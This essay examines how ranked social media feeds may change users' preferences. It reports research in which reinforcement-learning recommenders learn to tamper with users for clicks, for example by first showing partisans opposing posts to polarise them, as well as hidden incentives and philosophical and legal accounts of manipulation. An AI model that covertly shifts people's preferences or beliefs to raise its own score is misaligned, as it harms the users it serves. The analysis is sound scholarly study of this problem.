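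The share of trapped users is uncertain. When students put a price on a four-week break taken together, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users valued the app negatively. When asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes. Perhaps some TikTok users would welcome a month off with their friends but want the app back afterwards. Some people may also be willing to pay for the break because they disapprove of what TikTok does to others, even if they feel no pressure to use it themselves. College students, most of whose friends live nearby, may feel more pressure than a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group.

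The trap also doesn't depend on ranking, because students could miss out just as badly by staying off a chronological feed that their friends used. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting design features that increase the fear of missing out. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram named that fear as their main reason for staying, compared with 40 percent on TikTok, where posts from friends matter less, so such restrictions might help more on Instagram.

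If the researchers are right, experiments that pay individuals to quit understate what people would gain by quitting together, because each participant leaves while her friends stay. Australia's law could release children from the trap if nearly all their accounts closed at once, but many children have kept theirs so far. One teenager who had lost Instagram, and so belongs in the bottom row of the table, told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out."

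## Learning preferences and changing them

What a feed shows people can change what they want. Such a change is called a preference shift, and it is hard to detect. A man who had no interest in boxing may watch it every night after a year on TikTok, and the company could then truthfully say that it shows him what he likes.

### Why clicks on a topic rise

Suppose he clicks on two of the first ten boxing videos the app shows him and, three months later, on six out of ten. At least four things could explain the increase.

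| Explanation | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a preference | He always liked title fights, and the app stopped showing him amateur bouts | The software's estimate |
| Discovering a preference | He had never seen boxing, and liked it as soon as he saw a good match | His knowledge of his own tastes |
| Changing a belief | He already wanted to get fit, and a video convinced him that boxing would help | His view of what boxing is good for |
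| Preference shift | Boxing bored him at first, but he came to enjoy it after dozens of matches | What he wants |

There is no sharp line between discovering a preference and changing one. Someone who loves mangoes at the first bite probably already had the taste, but if someone learns to like olives after twenty attempts, it is less clear whether she discovered a taste or acquired one.

An app's records can look the same for users who click for different reasons. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one because politics interests her and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, although she is much more likely to click on an article about national politics.

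To narrow down the explanations, a company could hide boxing from a random half of its new users for three months, then show everyone the same ten boxing videos. If both halves clicked equally often, the earlier videos had not changed anyone, and any rise in clicks came from better selection. If the half that had seen boxing clicked more, the videos had changed those users, but researchers would have to question them to find out whether they had discovered a taste, changed a belief or acquired a new preference. The same doubt applies to the people on X who followed different accounts after they switched to the ranked feed.

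### How changing a user can raise the score

An invented example shows why a system might learn to change people. An app shows a user two posts, one after the other, and chooses topic X or topic Y for each. The user clicks on a post about X with probability 0.5. The probability for a post about Y is 0.4, or 0.8 if the user has already seen one about Y.

| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
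|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| X | Y | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Y | X | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Y | Y | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A ranker that maximises clicks at each step picks X both times, for a total of 1.0. One that maximises total clicks picks Y both times, for 1.2. The second ranker gives up 0.1 clicks at the first step and gains 0.3 at the second, and the gain comes entirely from the change in the user. If Y had stayed at 0.4, two posts about Y would have received only 0.8.

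Systems of this kind usually count later rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones. If a click at the second step counts for γ times as much as one at the first, Y is the better choice whenever

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which means whenever γ is above one third.

A system can learn to change people without being programmed to do so. Reinforcement learning software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the highest total score. It can do this from records in which people who saw Y early clicked more later, without any concept of a preference. A step-by-step ranker can also change the user by accident. If it tries Y once, the probability that the user clicks on Y rises to 0.8, and the ranker picks Y from then on. But it cannot learn that the later clicks justified showing the first post about Y.

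The numbers don't show whether the change is bad. Y could be a conspiracy theory or chamber music.

### Hidden incentives

In this research, a system has an "incentive" to do something if doing it would raise the system's score, whether or not the system has wishes or intentions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the training method prevents the system from learning to act on it. The step-by-step ranker's incentive to show Y is hidden because its training gives it no credit for later clicks.

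Krueger and colleagues warn that an apparently harmless change in training can reveal a hidden incentive. They tested this with a simple game in which one move earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Programs trained only on the current round almost always took the half point, as intended. The researchers then added a common technique that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to give up the half point tended to survive. In large populations, the programs often ended up giving it up to score more in later rounds, although the basic training never rewarded this.

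Something similar could happen if a company tests several rankers for weeks and keeps the one that brings the most people back. Each ranker might predict only the next click, but the company would still be selecting for rankers that change users in ways that make them more likely to return.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made people more interested in similar ones, and people visited less if they disliked what they saw. The added technique made the software better at predicting clicks. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of people using the site change faster.

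Clicks can also be misleading because the average changes when some users leave. If half of a site's users click on 60 percent of its boxing videos and the other half click on 20 percent, the average is 40 percent. If the second half leaves, the average rises to 60 percent, though nobody's taste has changed.

The researchers proposed repeatedly moving each copy to a different set of users so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This remedy worked in the simple games but not on the simulated news site.

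### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender raises its long-term score by changing users' preferences or opinions. They say a system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on what users want. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but nobody can directly observe what the system would have learned in that case, so the definition is easiest to apply in a simulation.

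In one simulation, a system recommended 30 posts to each simulated user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Every post from the opposing side raised the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

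The system learned a three-stage strategy. It first tested what the user liked. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the second half of the session, it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked.

The polarising strategy collected about as many clicks as a simple alternative, which chose sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising strategy anyway. But the similar results also suggest that a company could avoid the strategy without losing many clicks, at least in this small example.

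The result depends on the assumption that posts from the other side make people more partisan. Earlier research supports this assumption in some settings, but Nyhan and colleagues detected no such change when they showed Facebook users more from the other side. The simulation shows that software can learn to exploit a weakness if users have it, but it can't show that they do.

### Estimating and penalising shifts

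*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict how a new ranking would change users before releasing it. The method trains a model on past choices to estimate how users' preferences develop, then tests the new ranking on simulated users.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Some preferences also made users more predictable and therefore easier to satisfy. They scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

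| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Preferences at the start | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises each step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the total | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the total, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised the total produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things that were worthless by their original standards. The step-by-step recommender shifted users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty kept users much closer to their original preferences, as intended, but it reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the same recommender without it, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

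This was also a simulation, which Carroll and colleagues say they set up so that changing people's preferences would be advantageous. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the boxing example shows that this link is uncertain.

### What companies' feeds maximise

Whether these incentives matter in practice depends partly on whether real feeds maximise long-run results, and some have done so for years. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that tries to minimise the time until a user next opens the app. Like X, Kuaishou adds up weighted predictions, but it uses reinforcement learning to choose eight weights afresh for each request. After about 100 days, people with this system opened the app 0.45 percent more often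 than people with the company's earlier method, and the number of daily users was 0.2 percent higher. Kuaishou then began using the system for all users.

The company continued this work in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), which describes a system that learns to build lasting relationships between viewers and creators. In a test on a fifth of Kuaishou's short-video users in late 2024, the system raised weekly retention by 0.021 percent, which the company considers a large gain at its scale.

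However, "reinforcement learning" in a company's paper does not always mean a system plans far ahead. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with it to generate recommendations, but the reward is a predicted score for each video, based on actions such as watching and liking. *RecoMind* (2025) plans further ahead, but only to the end of the current session. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.8 percent compared with a step-by-step recommender.

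Other companies have chosen simpler methods. Pinterest, where people save images and ideas, has changed how it ranks its home feed, related posts, search results and notifications to bring people back more often. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that reinforcement learning remains difficult to use in a live service, so they instead looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether an occasional visitor will become a regular one. Saving posts and exploring a subject in depth predicted this, but skimming many subjects did not. They trained ordinary prediction models to favour posts that lead to the predictive behaviour. Netflix does something similar for films and programmes. According to *GenRec* (2026), the company gives more weight in training to actions correlated with long-term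 satisfaction, and finds this easier than full reinforcement learning.

These simpler methods don't remove the incentive to change users, which depends on whether a post gets credit for what the user does later. Suppose an ordinary model predicts how many clicks will follow over the next two steps if the app shows Y now. If its records include enough people who saw Y twice, it will predict 1.2 clicks for Y and 1.0 for X, and rank Y first.

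Pinterest also rewards new interests directly, by counting an example double in training when someone engages with a post unlike their established interests. In a test, this raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18 percent. Wang and colleagues describe this as helping users connect with new uses of the site. Someone who came for recipes might start planning a garden and be glad she did. Pinterest benefits equally whether it discovered or created her interest in gardening.

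Evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore shows that several large feeds are designed to bring people back, more often by optimizing short-term proxies for retention than by applying reinforcement learning to retention itself. X's published formula still adds up predicted immediate actions. The companies report more visits, more time spent and more saved posts. These gains could come from matching posts to users' existing preferences better, from changing those preferences, or from both.

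Going back to maximising one click at a time would not solve the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use clickbait as an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the app less later, so only a system that counts later clicks can learn to avoid it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon gives a system more ways to change people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also makes the system account for delayed losses.

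### What to compare a changed preference with

To decide whether a feed has distorted someone's preferences, we need some idea of what those preferences would or should have been. Carroll and colleagues examined eight standards that a system could follow when people's preferences change, and found a serious problem with each. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he will come to believe them and want more.

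One baseline is how Bob would have changed with no feed. This allows for people changing anyway, but it treats whatever would have happened as the ideal. Without the feed, Bob might have picked up the same theories from a brother-in-law, or never found a hobby he would have loved. "No feed" is also hard to define on a social network, since his friends would still be using theirs.

Carroll and colleagues ideally wanted to know how preferences develop in someone who can see everything and take it all in. As a practical substitute, their 2022 simulation used a random feed. A random feed prevents a ranker from steering the person, but it still favours whoever posts most, and much of it would probably bore Bob, who might leave.

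A third standard is for the system to serve the preferences Bob had when he joined. This protects him if he joined as a sceptic, but if he joined as a believer and later began to have doubts, the system would steer him back towards belief. The standard also does not always prevent a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his earlier preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

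The remaining option is to ask Bob afterwards whether he endorses the change. People often come to value things they first resisted, such as exercise or difficult music, and their later judgement may be better informed. But once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will be grateful that he was shown them, so a system judged by his later approval could earn that approval by changing him.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a system may influence people only if every version of them it could produce would prefer the result to having no system. Language lessons might pass this test. In Bob's case, the sceptic and the believer disagree, so the system would not be allowed to act.

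The baselines are still useful for finding the worst cases. If a woman would once have rejected a change, a random feed would not have produced it, and she now regrets it, we can call the change bad without settling which standard is correct. The hard cases are those like the boxing fan, who had no opinion beforehand and is happy now.

### Users who adapt and resist

Most of these models treat users as passive, but people can notice that a feed is changing them and use it less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who do this. Each person has an original opinion between −1 and 1, and is also influenced by friends and by any recommended post they click on. With one possible set of weights, the rule is

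after a click: new opinion = 0.4 × original opinion + 0.2 × friends' average + 0.4 × recommended post

after no click: new opinion = ⅔ × original opinion + ⅓ × friends' average

Suppose everyone starts at 0 and the app always recommends posts at 1. The table shows where one user's opinion settles.

| Behaviour | Final opinion |
|---|---|
| She and her friends click on everything | 0.50 |
| She stops clicking, but her friends continue | 0.17 |
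| She and her friends all stop clicking | 0 |

She avoids two thirds of the change by ignoring recommendations, but the feed still influences her through her friends. In the full model, people click less often each time they find that their opinion has moved too far. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from a person's original view, that person's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. Whether this makes the person better off depends on how much they value keeping their opinion compared with enjoying the posts.

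The model assumes that people can tell how far they have moved. Real users may not be able to, since the X users studied by Epstein and colleagues overestimated how well their feeds matched their values. The model also uses the earlier self as its standard, so a person who changes her mind because of good evidence counts as having drifted.

Resistance by individuals may also have little effect if creators adapt. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users who hold on to part of their original opinions and creators who move towards the views of whoever watches them. When the ranker always recommends the closest match, each creator gets an audience that already largely agrees with them, and creators gather into separate clusters of opinion. The simulated users become more clustered too.

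Schüepp and colleagues also designed a ranking that takes account of the views of a user's friends, friends of friends and so on. Widening this circle led to fewer clusters but less satisfied users. However, satisfaction in the model means how close a post is to the user's current opinion, so any added variety counts as a loss, even for someone who would have welcomed it.

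## When influence counts as manipulation

A feed that turns a man into a boxing fan has changed what he wants. A friend who kept inviting him to matches might have done the same, and few people would call that manipulation. A critic who calls the feed manipulative has to find something wrong with how it changes people, and philosophers disagree about what that would be.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Rational persuasion offers someone reasons and leaves the choice to them. Coercion, such as a threat at gunpoint, removes every acceptable option but one. Guilt trips, nagging and flattery are neither, but neither is dressing smartly for an interview, which seems harmless. A good definition of manipulation would therefore include guilt trips and exclude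 dressing smartly.

### Three definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the manipulator deliberately steers someone's decisions in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Suppose a company discovered that a woman can't look away from posts about illness late at night, and set her feed to show them then. If she thought the posts appeared by chance, this definition would count it as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about chatbots, similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them.

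The main objection is that some manipulation happens in plain sight. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter how sick with fear her parents will be if she visits New York. His aim is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues would answer that if she could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, he coerced her. Klenk also objects that their definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being a manipulator if the buyer noticed what he was doing. Governments might then teach the public to spot the tricks instead of stopping companies from using them.

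Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. The ideal for attention is especially relevant to feeds, because the order of posts largely determines what people attend to. A father whose feed is full of child abductions may have no false beliefs about abductions, yet worry about them constantly and forget to check his daughter's car seat.

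In Noggle's original account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals. An engineer who sincerely thinks that furious replies are healthy debate would therefore not be manipulating anyone by promoting them. Other philosophers close this loophole with an objective standard, but applying one requires deciding, for example, how angry people ought to be about an election result. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. This would cover a feed that keeps a nurse scrolling at 2 a.m. although she knows she should sleep.

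Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. One person manipulates another if

- he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

To judge whether influence is manipulative, we can ask whether someone would have used the same method to influence another person even if it had shown that person no reasons. A meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if its designers chose them because they help users remember why they wanted to meditate, but they are if the designers chose them because they make people open the app. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement would usually count as manipulative by this test, since the ranking gives a reply the same number of points whether or not the user had a good reason to write it.

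Klenk's definition is broad enough to include much ordinary selling and some parenting. Klenk accepts this, and adds that manipulation is not always wrong. A critic who adopts this definition can easily show that a feed is manipulative, but must then explain why that manipulation is wrong.

### Criteria for AI systems

A ranking system can influence people in ways that nobody at the company planned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features to look for in such cases:

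- **Incentive:** changing people would raise the system's score in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts on that incentive systematically, not by accident.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into a single definition, because each causes problems. For example, a system that orders maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, since someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated.

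We can test for intent in this sense by asking whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans do in defining user tampering. In the earlier example of rankers that gain by changing users, the ranker that maximised total clicks showed topic Y twice. If we retrained it on users whom the first post didn't affect, it would show topic X twice instead, so its choice depends on changing the user. A ranker that maximised one click at a time would show X twice for both groups of users, so it would lack this kind of intent.

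Running such a test on a real feed would require the company's help. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to help, because proof of manipulation would damage them. They consider it plausible that feeds have already learned simple forms of manipulation, such as promoting clickbait and posts that make people angry, but add that supply and demand among users and creators could also explain why such content spreads.

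### The charge in four premises

The argument that feeds manipulate people can be set out like this:

1. The feed changes what users believe or want.
2. It does so other than by giving them reasons.
3. Its influence is hidden from users, or indifferent to their interests.
4. Someone is answerable for it.

A defender of feeds could reject any of the four, and a critic has a reply in each case.

### Whether the feed changes people

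Several large experiments support one defense of ranked feeds, which is that they don't change people's opinions and so can hardly manipulate people into new ones. Guess and colleagues, for instance, turned off ranking for Facebook and Instagram users and detected no change in their political attitudes.

The critic can reply that turning ranking on did shift X users' opinions, and that large changes in a few people may not show up in an average. The critic could also set aside beliefs and wants and argue only that ranking changes what people do. This is much easier to show, because people given chronological feeds in the Facebook and Instagram experiment spent far less time on the apps. But it supports only the narrower charge that feeds manipulate people into staying, not into a view of the world.

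The definitions also differ on whether an attempt counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues think manipulation has to succeed, whereas Klenk's test depends only on what the manipulator does. A company that tried to hook a user and failed would be manipulative according to Klenk but not Susser and colleagues.

### Whether the feed gives reasons

Posts often contain good reasons. The care worker who learned from a video that her employer owed her for driving time had good reason to be angry. A defender of the feed can say that it only delivered the argument, as a postman delivers a letter.

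But a set of true statements can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and so tells you about real recent crashes. A feed could do something similar without anyone planning it. Every success story in the feed of the would-be travel photographer from the earlier example could be true, but the mix gave her no good reason to think that a third of those who try succeed.

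A feed can't avoid influencing its users, but that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. Any feed must put something first, and newspaper editors also select what their readers see. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, make a similar point about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a crowded train, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

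Some selection is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every way of selecting. An editor who leads with a flood warning because readers need to know about it is trying to give them a reason to act. A ranker that puts the same warning first because people will share it would also put a false rumour first if people would share that. The premise is more convincing when applied to how feeds choose posts than to the posts themselves.

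People influenced by a careless method haven't necessarily been manipulated, either. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated only if an injustice explains it in the right way. The law and her payslip explain the care worker's anger. The company that ranked the video may have been careless about her reasons, but it doesn't seem to have wronged her by showing her a true one.

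### Whether the influence is hidden or indifferent

Platforms don't hide that they rank posts. X publishes its weights, Meta explains how its feed works, and X and Facebook users can switch to a chronological feed. If manipulation has to be hidden, this openness looks like a strong defence.

X's published ranking weights remove only some of its users' ignorance about their feeds. A woman may know that X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like without noticing that she has seen 40 posts about burglary this month, or that she has started to check the locks twice. The X users studied by Epstein and colleagues overestimated how well their feeds matched their values. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it exists, and that it is unclear which of these gaps in knowledge matters.

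Companies can answer the charge of indifference by pointing out that they rank posts lower if people are likely to report or mute them, and that they lose money if unhappy users leave. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to a jury in 2026, asking of people who weren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" The models by Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people may keep scrolling on impulse, and the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that they may stay because their friends do. A company that cared only about use would have no reason to correct either problem.

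Critics should also say what kind of indifference they mean. Klenk's definition concerns indifference to people's reasons, not their interests. A company might sincerely want to cheer up lonely users and fill their feeds with puppies because this improves their mood. It would care about their interests but not about whether they had any reason to feel better. Klenk's definition would class this as manipulation, though many users would be grateful for it.

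Both parts of the premise would be true if a company gave users a control that did nothing, as New York alleges TikTok did with its reset button. Users would not know that their feed was unchanged, and the company would be ignoring what they had clearly asked for.

### Whether anyone is answerable

A defender of engagement-ranked feeds could conclude that they have unfortunate effects but no manipulator, since a ranking system has no wishes of its own, its engineers don't choose individual posts, and the people who write the posts don't choose who sees them.

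The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers almost exactly this case. An algorithm tries out different content and notifications, keeps whatever increases engagement, and ends up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers think this isn't manipulation, because manipulation requires intent. Others say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that the algorithm is manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it.

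The philosopher Marcia Baron supports the last answer. She argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what he wants and to be reckless about how he does it. A platform company aims to increase engagement, and on this view it would be answerable for pursuing that aim recklessly, much as a delivery driver who speeds through a village to finish early is answerable if he hits someone, even though he wasn't trying to.

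Recklessness normally requires some awareness of the risk, so this reply is stronger against a company that has seen evidence of harm than against one that couldn't have expected it. The reply also doesn't make the company solely responsible, since an activist who writes a post to enrage people may be manipulating them too, however the feed is ranked.

### Testing the definitions on four cases

The table applies the three definitions to cases that resemble an engagement-ranked feed in some ways but not in others.

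| Case | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chronological feed filled by the same loud posters | No | No | No, at least by the company |
| A friend who picks the same posts | Only if he hides what he is doing | Only if he wants to mislead or inflame her | Only if he doesn't care about her reasons |
| A user who knows how ranking works and scrolls on | No | Yes, if she thinks she should stop | Yes |
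| A company that learns of a harm and changes nothing | Yes, if users can't easily find out | Disputed | Yes |

In the first case, as in the earlier example of the 30 hostile posters, a user of a chronological feed concludes that hostile people are common. Her belief falls short of the ideal, but the company wasn't trying to produce it and didn't choose the order of posts for its effect on her. The posters might be manipulating her, but the company isn't, so false beliefs alone don't prove manipulation. A critic who mainly cares about false beliefs has almost as much reason to object to this feed as to a manipulative one, and can do so without calling it manipulation.

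The same posts can inform or manipulate someone, depending on why they were chosen. If a man sends a friend ten posts about crime because she is about to rent a flat and should know about the area, he is informing her. If he sends the same ten because she always rings him when she is frightened, and he likes the company, he is manipulating her. An engagement ranker is closer to the second case, since it selects posts for the response they will get.

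She can also ask a friend why he sent a post, and she would expect him to stop if his posts were making her ill. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. People may reasonably expect less from an app funded by advertising than from a friend, although a company that promises its app will show them "what matters to you" invites them to expect more.

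The definitions differ most on users who understand how ranking works. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still feels more resentful towards the media and the left after browsing. Nobody has hidden anything important from her, so this isn't manipulation under the first definition, but Klenk thinks it is.

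Carroll and colleagues would say that someone who is aware of an influence and agrees to it is persuaded, and someone who is aware of it but doesn't agree is coerced. Neither description fits Marianne well. She hasn't agreed to become more resentful, but nobody has forced her to open Twitter. Noggle's newer account fits her better. If she thinks she ought to stop and doesn't, the feed is exploiting a mistake. If she has decided that an angry half-hour is worth it to keep up with the news, she may not be making a mistake. The company's method would still be manipulative under Klenk's definition, which depends on how the company chose the method and not on how Marianne responds.

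In the last case, a company discovers that its feed harms some teenagers and doesn't change it. On Klenk's definition the feed may have been manipulative all along, so the discovery changes how much we blame the company more than it changes what the company is doing. On Noggle's original definition the discovery could matter a great deal, because the company now knows that it is making people's beliefs or emotions worse. But people can know that their actions will have an effect without trying to bring it about, as when a doctor gives chemotherapy knowing that it will make the patient sick.

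Henry Ashton's definition of intent, one of those Carroll and colleagues review, gives a way to tell these apart. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it, and benefited from it. The doctor gains nothing from the sickness. By the same test, a company intends a harm only if it gains from the harm itself. TikTok plainly had an alternative when it withheld a safeguard against runs of sad videos. Whether it benefited depends on whether those runs increased use of the app, which was one of the things it wanted to measure.

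### The Los Angeles verdict

A court can hold a company responsible for a feed without deciding whether the feed manipulated anyone. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram a few years later, and testified that she became addicted and that the addiction worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with her before the trial.

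Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, and the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) report these findings:

| Issue | What the jury found about both companies |
|---|---|
| Negligence | They designed their platforms negligently |
| Warning | They knew the platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, for minors and didn't warn adequately |
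| Causation | Their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm |
| Conduct | They acted with malice, oppression or fraud |

Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each point. The jury split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on damages and how to divide them. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the companies and deter others. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, making their shares $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

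Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that the jurors did not have to decide whether the companies had created Kaley's problems. The companies blamed abuse at home, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But a harm can have more than one substantial factor, so a jury could accept that a girl was already depressed because of her family and still conclude that compulsive scrolling had made her considerably worse.

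The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post. They considered features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. Kaley testified that she constantly compared herself with others, but the jury was not judging whether particular posts had given her false beliefs about how people look. None of the reported findings separates the effect of ranking from that of the other features, so we can't tell whether the jury would have reached the same verdict on a chronological feed with infinite scroll.

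The verdict is therefore most relevant to the fourth premise, that someone is answerable. The jury could find negligence without finding that anyone at the companies wanted to hurt Kaley, and it treated what the companies knew as important. This is close to the case of the company that learns of a harm and leaves the design unchanged.

The finding about warnings is closer to the idea of hidden influence, but a warning would deal with only part of the problem. Suppose Instagram had told Kaley on every visit that the app could be addictive. The influence would have been less hidden, but Klenk would still object if Meta had designed the feed without caring about her reasons for staying. A warning also doesn't do much for someone like Kaley, who testified that upsetting experiences online made her feel bad but that being away from social media made her feel worse.

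One verdict is limited evidence about feeds in general. The jury heard about a single person whose life had been difficult in other ways, and according to YouTube's records, she watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average. But jurors saw internal documents and heard executives questioned under oath, which academic researchers rarely get to do. The trial was a test case for about 2,000 other lawsuits.

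The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. That case dealt more directly with deception, but it concerned Meta's public statements rather than how its feeds ordered posts.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' attempts to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). She also refused them a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube did the same on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In mid-July, neither company had yet submitted its arguments. During the trial, they repeatedly objected that the evidence extended to content protected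 by Section 230, so the appeals may depend on whether a court can separate a feed's design from the posts in it.

### Two European laws

Two European Union laws explicitly forbid manipulation, but neither defines it. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans under certain conditions AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

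| | AI Act, Article 5 | Digital Services Act, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems | The interfaces of online platforms |
| Must the technique be purposeful? | Yes, unless it is subliminal | No |
| Effect on decisions | People must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Deceiving or manipulating users is enough |
| Harm | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | Not required |

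The word "purposefully" raises the same question as the fourth premise. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the draft law, suggests that the word should distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, much as Carroll and colleagues do. A ranker that reliably changed users to raise its score could then count as acting purposefully, even if no employee had planned it. If the word instead requires a human plan, the ban would not cover most feeds.

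The rest of Article 5 is less strict about intent. It applies if a technique has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. According to the law's preamble, nobody need have intended the harm, and harm can accumulate over time. This matters for feeds because watching one more video is unlikely to hurt anyone significantly on its own.

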